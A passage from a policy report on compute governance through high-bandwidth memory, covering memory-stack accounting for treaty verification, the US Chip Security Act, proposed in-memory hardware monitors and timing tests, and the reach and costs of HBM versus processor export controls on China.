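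Some proposals mention memory production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip factories report how many AI chips they make, and that inspectors compare these reports with factory logs, customs documents and purchases by cloud companies. It separately lists equipment and materials to track, including the machines for making HBM but not the HBM stacks.

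Scher and colleagues' draft treaty comes closest to accounting for memory stacks. It would monitor chip production from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and installation. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. But the draft leaves the methods to an annex that hasn't been written. It would register chips, but it has no formula for comparing the number of stacks leaving memory plants with the number inside those chips.

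### What a second count would add

A count of logic dies would depend mostly on TSMC's records in Taiwan, while a memory count would use records from two South Korean companies and an American one. To hide a batch of chips from both counts, a developer would need false records from a memory maker as well as from the processor makers.

A hidden batch of AI chips would also stand out more in HBM than in advanced logic, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use most of the world's HBM but little of its advanced logic. If they secretly built 3 percent more chips than they declared, the extra chips would take up about 2.7 percent of the HBM and less than 0.4 percent of the logic, based on the companies' 2025 shares. TSMC knows which design it prints on each wafer, so accurate logic records would reveal the extra chips anyway, but the memory count would matter if those records were false.

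The stack count and the chip count would not be fully independent, because TSMC packages most AI chips and also makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4. Each stack needs exactly one base die, so TSMC's deliveries would give inspectors a useful check on SK Hynix, but TSMC could then falsify part of the evidence for both counts. American inspectors would probably want a second count most in China, but it would add the least there because the memory makers, logic factories and packaging plants all answer to the same government.

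Counting memory would do little about chips that already exist. About 4.5 million of the AI chips in Epoch AI's data have not been matched to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are outside supervision, so the old chips would still matter even if new production soon made them a small share of the total.

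Memory stacks made before the agreement but not yet built into chips cause a similar problem. Chinese companies had stockpiled millions of stacks by the end of 2024. A government that understated its opening stock could secretly build chips with the undeclared stacks, and the account would still balance. The account would also miss chips without HBM, which may make up half of Huawei's output in 2026.

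A gap in the account also wouldn't show where the missing chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to spot. The 240,000 H100s in the example could be split among 24 sites of about 10,000 each.

### Serial numbers and location checks

Once a stack is part of a chip, inspectors can follow it only by following the chip. If memory makers gave every stack a serial number and packaging plants recorded which chip it went into, inspectors could list the missing stacks instead of just estimating how many are missing. Differences in bookkeeping dates would no longer matter. However, inspectors would still miss any stack that left the memory plant before it had a number.

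The draft treaty applies this idea to whole chips. Governments would update their registers, including serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Between inspections, a chip could help confirm its location by answering a signal, or "ping", from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. The H100 has such a key, but they doubt that it is secure against a determined government. They estimate that chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop.

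The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. It had not become law by November 18, when Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill and that the final text should come out in December.

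Huizenga's (2026) version, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. This could be a ping, a periodic audit at the buyer's site, or a written confirmation from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The department could not require a kill switch or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Rehman objects that the audits need not be unannounced, so a buyer could remove incriminating items before the auditors arrived.

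The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Huizenga's amendment would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Even then, it would leave a large gap in a count of memory stacks, because the requirements do not apply to chips in the United States.

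It is less clear whether the Act would cover memory. The original bill, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines the products it covers by their export-control numbers. Loose HBM is in category 3A090.c, so a definition that included all of 3A090 could cover it, but the checks are designed for finished chips. An auditor could count loose stacks in a warehouse, but a stack has no network connection, so it can't answer a ping. Memory inside an exported AI chip would be covered along with the chip. Either way, Huizenga's amendment does not require memory makers to declare their total production, which is the first figure a memory account would need.

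## Could memory report what an AI chip is doing?

In principle, HBM could reveal most of what an AI chip is doing, because a large model's weights and much of its working data pass through it. But no HBM on sale can report on this traffic, and no memory maker appears to have announced plans to make HBM that can. With today's chips, memory supports only a cruder test, which shows whether a block of data is still in a chip's own HBM.

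### The guarantee chiplet

The main proposal for a monitor in memory is James Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025). Petrie would put a small open-source die, or "guarantee chiplet", beneath the HBM stacks in an AI chip. There it could observe everything the processor reads from or writes to memory, including the weights, the KV cache, training data and the programs the processor runs. The chiplet would use this traffic to produce attestations, which are signed statements from hardware about its own state or activity that outsiders can check.

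The simplest thing to attest is a snapshot, a copy of the memory's contents at one moment. It could show how large a model is and whether the memory holds gradients and optimizer statistics, which training needs but decode does not. The chiplet could also record the processor's instructions. Neither record would prove that the processor did the work its operator declared, so Petrie also proposes checking random samples of the computations and data transfers.

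Suppose an operator declares that the chip multiplied matrix A by matrix B and stored the result as C. The chiplet copies A and B as the processor reads them, and C as the processor writes it. A computer the inspectors trust then repeats the multiplication. If the result differs from C, either the declaration is false or the record is faulty. If the result matches, the inspectors still have to confirm that this step belongs to the declared job, for example by checking that A contains the declared model's weights.

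Freivalds' algorithm greatly reduces the arithmetic needed for such checks. To check whether AB = C, the inspector picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr, which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors. Each round catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five rounds miss it at most about 3 percent of the time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses five rounds to check matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. At that size, the algorithm needs about 2,000 times less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication.

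A chiplet under a single stack would not be enough. AI chips usually spread each block of data over all their stacks to use the full bandwidth, so a chiplet under one of eight stacks would record only about an eighth of each matrix. Chiplets under different stacks would have to combine their records, and any stack without one would leave a gap in almost every sample.

### How many samples would inspectors need?

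If a fraction *p* of the declared segments of work is false and inspectors check *k* segments at random, then

> chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1 percent of segments are false, the chance that 500 checks catch at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent, regardless of the total amount of work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to records of network traffic. They calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence.

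In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the work equals the output of 1,000 chips. At 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would take almost ten months to reach the European Union's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to falsify much more than 1 percent, which would be even easier to detect.

The formula assumes that the operator commits to its account of the work before learning which segments inspectors will check, and that inspectors choose each segment independently. It also assumes that every false segment fails its check. But rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. If that tolerance let half the false segments pass, the chance of detection would fall to 92 percent. Small amounts of cheating are much harder to find. If only one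 segment in 10,000 were false, 500 checks would have a 5 percent chance of finding one, and it would take about 30,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

The declared segments must also cover everything the chip did, because sampling a list of jobs can't reveal a job that is missing from the list. A monitor in memory has an advantage here because it could count every byte transferred. If the declared jobs accounted for only 90 percent of the traffic, inspectors could ask about the rest.

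### Where else could a monitor go?

The chiplet is one version of a broader idea called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding an auditable "guarantee processor" to AI chips to monitor how people use them. A secure enclosure would protect it from tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the same series, compare several places for this processor:

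| Place for the monitor | What it could observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Server's main processor, with its built-in security features | Code and data loaded for each job | Physical attacks may defeat it |
| Small processors on the AI chip's logic die | The chip's internal state | Outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary design |
| Network card | Data moving between servers | It has to request data from HBM to observe work inside a server |
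| Server management module | Board readings such as power use | It is off the main data path, so readings are easier to fake |
| HBM | Weights and other data in memory | It needs new memory hardware |

The network card has been called a strong candidate for reporting what an AI chip is doing, partly because a data centre can swap it for one from another manufacturer. HBM would take longer to change but would give more direct access to the chip's work.

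The chiplet should also be hard to bypass because of its position. Monfared and colleagues cite a cheap attack that used a device placed on the connection to ordinary DDR5 memory to break the security features of server processors. HBM's connections are inside the package, so an attacker would have to open the package without ruining it.

Removing HBM from a finished package is difficult but not impossible. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that users in China were desoldering HBM to reuse it, although those packages may have been unusually easy to take apart. A government with enough skill might replace monitored stacks with unmonitored ones. It could also leave the package closed and attack the chiplet by briefly changing its supply voltage, which Petrie and Aarne explain can make a chip accept unauthorised firmware.

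### Do more capable base dies help?

Base dies are already becoming more like processors, for commercial reasons. HBM4 has twice as many data wires as HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* explains that routing that many wires on a base die made with DRAM technology was nearly impossible. Memory makers therefore switched to logic-chip manufacturing processes, which leave room for other functions.

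At a chip conference, Samsung presented a three-stage plan for using that room, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The company would first move the memory controller, which manages reads and writes, from the processor to the base die. It would then add self-test circuits, sensors for temperature, voltage and aging, and small processing elements that take over some of the main processor's work. Finally, it would stack the DRAM directly with the processor and remove the interposer.

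Other engineers have proposed similar arrangements. *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) System Assembly* (2021) describes a chiplet that contains the memory controller and sits under the HBM, close to the position Petrie has in mind. In *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (2025), Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues, of Intel and AMD, propose connecting existing HBM to the processor through a separate logic die. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) considers dividing the controller between the processor and the base die.

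The first two stages of Samsung's plan would make monitoring easier. A controller in the base die handles the address of every transfer, and the processing elements could run checks on the data. A manufacturer could then add monitoring to a part it already makes, without fitting another chiplet. But Samsung's plan includes no functions designed for governance. The sensors and tests are meant to improve reliability and yield, and the security feature that Tom's Hardware describes in HBM4 only protects stored data from a kind of attack that corrupts neighbouring memory cells.

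Custom base dies could also make monitoring harder. Petrie expects the common HBM standard to let one chiplet work with several companies' processors, but custom dies may use different connections. Synopsys' *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) at the AI Crossroads* (2025) presents customisation and standardisation as alternatives for the industry. A base die designed to Nvidia's requirements would be less independent of Nvidia, so inspectors would lose some of the benefit of having a monitor outside the processor. Samsung's last stage seems to leave no separate layer between the DRAM and the processor where a chiplet could go.

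### Obstacles to monitoring from memory

The most obvious problem is the amount of data. *Accelerate AI Workloads with Rambus HBM4E Memory Controller* (Cox, 2026) reports a speed of 4.1 terabytes per second for each HBM4E stack, or more than 32 terabytes per second for a chip with eight stacks. Recording all of it would produce about 2.8 million terabytes per chip per day, and a fast network card carries only 0.1 terabytes per second. The chiplet would therefore have to copy a small sample, such as one block in 1,000, or about 4 gigabytes per second for each stack.

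Snapshots are smaller, but sending the 288 gigabytes in an Nvidia B300 over such a network card would still take about three seconds. Instead, the chiplet could release a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the full copy for inspectors to examine later.

An operator might encrypt data before writing it to HBM, so that the chiplet would record meaningless numbers. This might not slow the chip much during decode, when much of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Inspectors would notice that the samples did not match the declared work, but they would need the keys to find out what the chip was doing. Any monitoring agreement would therefore have to ban such encryption or require operators to hand over the keys.

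The chiplet would also miss intermediate results that stay in SRAM on the logic die. Programmers often combine several steps there to avoid slow memory access, so inspectors might have to repeat the whole sequence to check its final result. Hiding an entire large model this way would be much harder, because its weights don't fit in the SRAM of an ordinary AI chip. But the method would not work on Cerebras's SRAM-based chips, or on Huawei's 950PR if that chip has no HBM.

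Governments would also have to trust whoever made the monitor. A Chinese inspector might distrust a chiplet from an American or South Korean company, and an American inspector would have similar doubts about one from CXMT. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing a published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or using processors from three manufacturers and taking a majority vote.

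Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. They would place a device on every data connection into and out of a data centre and record hashes of the traffic. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let each side check what the other received. The device would make it hard to take the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not directly reveal the work, which a monitor in memory could do.

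Access to HBM also puts developers at risk, because the memory contains the weights of models they want to keep secret. Ideally, the guarantee processor would do its checks inside the chip and release only a signed verdict. But Petrie and Aarne warn that breaking into one device could be enough to steal a model, so a badly designed monitor might make theft easier.

Extra circuits would also add cost and heat. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developers could accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. They would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing blocks in a Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the total. Heat is already a problem under the stacks. Samsung expects power density in part of the base die to rise from 0.5 to more than 2 watts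 per square millimetre. Patel and colleagues identify HBM failures as the leading cause of GPU failures.

A chiplet could not monitor the millions of AI chips already in use, because adding one beneath a finished memory stack is impractical. Petrie and Aarne estimate that putting new hardware into all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Chips without it would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, monitored chips would replace the rest between late 2030 and late 2034.

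### A test for chips already in use

Monfared and colleagues published a different approach in February 2026 that requires no trust in the GPU or the server that controls it. An inspector fills most of the GPU's memory with random data. Then, at unpredictable times, the inspector sends fresh random numbers, which the GPU must combine with the stored data to calculate a set of hashes. The calculation jumps around the data in an order that depends on earlier results, so it is fast only if the data is in the GPU's own HBM. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for other work, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection. The inspector checks the answer and the time it took.

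The researchers tried this on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of stored data. Across 550 measurements, the GPU took more than 350 milliseconds longer to respond when the data was in the server's memory than in its own, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. They also ran language models on the GPU during the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit alongside the stored data, so some of the data went into the server's memory and the responses slowed noticeably. The difference was still clear when the inspector's computer was elsewhere on a network.

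In a ten-minute trial with challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, the test had a negligible effect on power use and the speed of the language models. The same team tried three other tests that keep the GPU busy with puzzles, and these used more power and slowed the models.

The memory test takes up 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes by design, so inspectors could not use it on a chip that needs that space for permitted work. It better suits chips that an operator says are idle or running small models. The remaining 20 gigabytes could still hold a model with up to 40 billion parameters in 4-bit form, if none of that space is used for a KV cache. Training at 16 bytes per parameter, the same space could fit a model with only about 1.2 billion parameters.

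Monfared and colleagues do not give rates of false alarms or missed violations, or set a formal threshold for a suspicious delay. They also accept that the test can't distinguish one H100 from another. An operator could store the data on a second H100, but if inspectors gave every GPU different data, this would use as much memory on the second GPU as it freed on the first. Even a perfect result would show only where the data was, not what the GPU was computing.

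Electrical measurements can provide some of that information. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used built-in readings such as power, temperature and memory use to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine Nvidia GPU models. An operator who controls the software could forge those readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current of one H200, but looked for any departure from recordings of permitted work. Accuracy can fall when operators disguise their work, and a probe requires physical access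 to the hardware. These methods work on existing chips, whereas the guarantee chiplet would require new ones. However, the chiplet could examine the data itself, while electrical readings show only the general type of work.

### Could memory enforce limits as well?

Memory could enforce some limits, but the case for this is weaker than the case for reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats the two as separate classes of mechanism. A monitor that reports only has to record activity and sign the result, while one that enforces a rule must be able to interfere with the chip. A monitor between the processor and its memory could do this by slowing transfers, locking part of the memory, or blocking access unless a regulator regularly renewed a licence. Petrie and Aarne describe similar licences for chip firmware, whose renewal would depend on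 evidence that the operator had followed the rules.

Most of these limits would be crude. Slower transfers would affect agents much more than pretraining. Locking part of the memory would hinder both, but a developer could spread the model over more chips. To stop only forbidden work, the monitor would have to detect it as it happened and make almost no mistakes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which contain 80,000 HBM stacks, and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If a monitor under each stack had wrongly blocked access once in a million hours, the monitors would have added about 100 interruptions over the same period.

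An enforcement system also has to withstand stronger attacks than a system that only verifies past behaviour. For verification, it may be enough that tampering leaves visible evidence, because an operator who wants to appear compliant has to avoid being caught. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also aims to support promises about a chip's future behaviour. A government that openly broke such a promise would not care about leaving evidence, and it could assign thousands of experts to disabling the monitors. The enclosure would therefore have to make the chip permanently unusable as soon as someone tampered with it.

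Such a mechanism would be dangerous for the chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne warn that a hidden flaw could let another government sabotage AI chips by shutting them down or introducing subtle errors. Countries that import most of their HBM would have good reason to refuse the mechanism.

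## How do memory controls compare with processor controls in reach and cost?

Denying China high-bandwidth memory reduces the number of AI chips it can make only when memory is scarcer there than processors, which has probably been true since 2025. Controls on processors reach further because they also limit the speed of each chip. The ban on memory sales has cost the companies that obey it fairly little, while controls on chipmaking tools cost American allies much more. None of these measures has much effect on AI laboratories in the United States.

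### The scarcer part sets the output

A packaging plant needs both processors and memory, so

> finished chips = packaging yield × the lesser of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Patel and colleagues report that Huawei, for example, obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. The Ascend 910B has one die and four memory stacks, and the 910C has two dies and eight stacks, so at four stacks per die, the TSMC dies needed 11.6 million stacks. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million, but Huawei's share may have been only 10.4 million, which would have left 300,000 dies without memory.

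Memory then clearly became scarcer than dies because of Chinese die production. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which would need nearly 10 million more memory stacks. They also estimated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips that year with unlimited memory, which implies a smaller surplus of dies.

The next table uses invented figures and ignores packaging failures:

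| | Dies are enough for | Stacks are enough for | Chips made | If dies are halved | If stacks are halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory is scarcer | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Supplies match | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Processors are scarcer | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

When memory is scarcer than dies, halving the supply of dies doesn't reduce chip output at first, but it limits how much output can grow if more memory becomes available. If smugglers brought in enough extra memory for 700,000 chips, output would rise to 1 million with the original supply of dies, but only to 500,000 with half as many. A regulator who doesn't know which part is scarcer also has reason to restrict both.

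Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 Huawei will have enough dies for more than 5 million 910C chips but enough memory for at most 300,000. If they are right, Huawei could lose 94 percent of its dies without making fewer chips. Even if it had dies for only 1 million chips, it could lose 70 percent of them with no effect on output.

The formula assumes a fixed design, and Huawei has changed its designs to need less HBM. The Ascend 950DT has two smaller dies and only four HBM stacks, and the 950PR apparently has no HBM. A stricter limit on processors would affect the 950PR, which may make up half of Huawei's output this year, but a stricter HBM ban would not.

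### How far processor controls reach

Processor controls apply to the machines that a chip factory can buy, the customers it can serve, and the finished chips. The limits on lithography machines have the most lasting effect. Without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that makes Nvidia's Rubin, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects this twofold gap to last until 2030, but once Nvidia begins stacking logic dies in 2028, its advantage per square millimetre of chip will be nearly fourfold.

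Lithography controls therefore reduce China's computing power even when memory is the scarcer part, because Huawei gets less arithmetic out of each memory stack. A ban on memory sales has no comparable effect on processors. Lithography controls also affect memory production, because CXMT makes DRAM with the same kind of immersion machine that SMIC uses for logic. Patel and colleagues say that one model still on sale to China, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometre processors. A ban on selling or servicing it would hold back both industries.

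Screening TSMC's customers is harder than screening buyers of HBM, because a front company can hide among the many ordinary customers for advanced logic. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used shell companies to have network switches made at TSMC, and that TSMC has made Huawei's data-centre processors. Legal orders help Huawei indirectly, because Xiaomi and Oppo can have their phone processors made in Taiwan, which leaves SMIC more capacity for AI chips.

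| | Memory | Processors | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Three companies make nearly all HBM | TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced logic, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines | Processors |
| Ease of storage | 13 million stacks fit into two cubic metres | So would Huawei's 2.9 million TSMC dies | Neither |
| Ease of detection | Large orders almost always mean AI chips | Orders for logic are ambiguous, but satellites can find large data centres | Memory before packaging, finished chips afterwards |
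| Substitutes | Slower memory works for prefill | Buyers can use more of the older, slower dies, at a cost in power and silicon | Processors |
| Time until China catches up | Usable HBM in quantity perhaps from 2027 or 2028 | Chips three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030 | Processors |
| Security features | None that can report on a chip's work | The H100 has a secret key for signing messages, though it may not withstand a determined government | Processors |

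The time until China catches up matters most for export controls, but the two entries measure different things. The memory entry is the date when CXMT can supply enough usable stacks, even if they are a generation or two old. The processor entry is the date when China matches Nvidia's performance, since SMIC can already make usable AI processors.

### Do H200 sales undo the memory controls?

Each Nvidia H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E totaling 141 gigabytes, memory that its makers could not normally sell to a Chinese chip designer. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell H200s to China case by case. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James,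 2026) reported that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The American government may not have caused the delay, as The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and several other internet companies later received similar numbers.

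Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Kress gave no reason, but the Chinese government had been restricting imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

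The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips, because it works out to only $4,000 per chip. At a more realistic $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. Nvidia may not yet count chips awaiting delivery as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

If the figure is right, those chips hold about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly four times as much as all the Huawei chips that Epoch AI expects to use Chinese HBM in 2026. Their combined arithmetic speed is about two-thirds that of Huawei's entire output for the year.

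The Trump administration defends H200 sales to China partly as a way to weaken Huawei, on the grounds that Chinese companies that can buy American chips won't want worse Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for the sales for months. AI Frontiers argues that the strategy depends on strict memory controls, because Huawei could make more chips that compete with the H200 if it had enough good HBM. But it also notes that the H200 gives Chinese companies high memory bandwidth without their having to import HBM stacks.

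Patel and colleagues made a broader case against such sales in September 2025, when Nvidia wanted to offer China a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. They argued that foreign chips would only tide China over until its own production grew. In their view, the United States should sell a better chip only when China can mass-produce a comparable one. They were less worried about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, because the United States could cut off that access later.

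Much of this dispute comes from disagreement over whether the controls should slow Huawei or Chinese AI developers. H200 sales give Huawei no memory, because nobody would dismantle an H200 to use its memory in a worse chip. But the sales give Chinese AI developers memory bandwidth, which undoes much of the memory ban's effect on Chinese AI without changing its effect on Huawei's production.

H200 sales would not take many customers from Huawei while it sells every chip it can make, but they could hurt it more by slowing improvements to its software. Epoch AI explains that Huawei's programming tools improve as Chinese laboratories use them and report problems, and that export controls push more of that work onto Huawei's chips. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Laboratories with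 plenty of H200s would have less reason to keep trying. Much of this argument is moot for now because the Chinese government is itself limiting H200 imports.

### What the controls cost

Before the December 2024 rush, Samsung's HBM sales to China were worth roughly $700 million a year, at about 400,000 stacks a month and $140 each. The rush brought forward more than a year of those sales, so Samsung lost little revenue until 2026. By then it could sell the memory elsewhere because of the worldwide shortage. The ban cost the other two suppliers little, since SK Hynix was nearly sold out and Micron had already left the Chinese market. The cost could grow if new plants end the shortage and the three companies need more customers.

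Restricting finished chips costs more in lost sales than restricting HBM. In one quarter, while the Chinese government was holding back imports, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were more than three times Samsung's yearly HBM sales there before the rush.

Tool controls cost American allies the most. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers depend on China, and Patel and colleagues say that many important suppliers get well over 40 percent of their revenue there. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Japan has a reason to delay matching American rules, because its companies can charge extra for rushed orders in the meantime. American competitors lose the business, which gives them a reason to complain.

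The friction may also spread to countries that have so far stayed out of the dispute. Patel and colleagues want controls on the components inside chipmaking tools, but they note that companies such as Switzerland's VAT Group could keep supplying China unless their governments imposed the controls too.

China can also retaliate. In 2025 it cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said resuming Nvidia's chip sales was necessary to restore those supplies. The United States thus relaxed a processor control to end the dispute, though China had also asked for looser HBM controls.

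In a newer measure, Notice No. 48 (2026), published on October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts for export. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15. Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register before they transfer any of the technologies abroad or license them to foreigners, even for deals already in progress.

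The notice leaves the technical definitions to an annex. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the restricted technologies include the design of 3D flash memory and of AI chips with side-by-side or stacked dies. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) adds that the rule covers DRAM but not finished chips. The rule could delay reported deals for Samsung and SK Hynix to license wafer-bonding patents from YMTC, China's leading flash maker.

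China's commerce ministry denies that it is targeting any country. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry plans near-automatic approval in several cases, including when Chinese companies have chips made abroad or do joint research there. The immediate effect on HBM should be small, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are well ahead of CXMT and don't need its designs. Bonding matters more, because future HBM will probably use related techniques. Samsung and SK Hynix also run memory plants in China, as Downing notes, so Beijing can pressure them in other ways.

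### Do controls speed up China's own industry?

A common objection to export controls is that they create a protected market for the industry they are meant to hold back. Without the memory ban, Chinese chip designers would probably have kept buying from Samsung, leaving CXMT little reason to make HBM. Even the threat of controls can help the targeted industry. Patel and colleagues say CXMT expected the United States to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools. The United States never listed CXMT, so the company gained the extra tools without facing the restriction.

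Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and that selling it chips will not change that goal. CXMT was founded in 2016. In May 2024, seven months before the memory ban, China set up a state investment fund that put $2 billion into the company.

The timing of these investments only partly supports the reply. When the fund began, the United States had restricted AI processors since 2022 and had been signalling controls on HBM for about two months. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking tools in 2022 but spent billions on them in 2024, which fits the objection at least as well. China's refusal to admit large numbers of H200s is better evidence for the reply, because it shows the government protecting domestic chipmakers even when American chips are available. But China may have learned from earlier bans not to rely on American chips.

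The objection that export controls speed up China's own production is probably stronger for memory than for processors. China was already spending heavily on DRAM and advanced logic, but by September 2025 CXMT had still not installed the equipment to convert its DRAM lines to HBM. The HBM ban may therefore have changed what CXMT makes more than how much it invests. Even if the ban brought Chinese HBM forward by a year or two, China would still have lost several years of foreign supply. Whether the ban was worth it depends on how much those years matter for AI.

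### What about laboratories in the United States?

Export controls apply to goods and technology that leave the country or go to restricted foreign buyers. The HBM rule therefore does not limit who may use an Nvidia chip with SK Hynix memory in a Texas data centre, or for what. If an American laboratory needs a licence to export chips to a site abroad, BIS could attach conditions, but the laboratory could avoid them by building at home. The memory ban may help American laboratories slightly, because their suppliers can buy memory that Chinese companies cannot.

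A domestic limit on memory would need a different legal basis. It could apply to the chip designers that buy HBM. The largest are American, so the US government would not depend on South Korea to enforce a quota.

A quota on high-bandwidth memory would limit the total number of new chips without determining who got them. Most AI laboratories buy or rent finished chips and don't buy memory separately. Google is an exception, since it designs its own chips and trains its own models. If the government cut Nvidia's memory supply by a tenth, chip prices would rise, and the richest laboratories could outbid universities and startups for what was left. A quota would also not affect the millions of chips already in use.

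A government that wants to restrain a particular laboratory would do better to regulate its finished chips, data centres or training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reach American laboratories this way, because it would supervise chips in every participating country.
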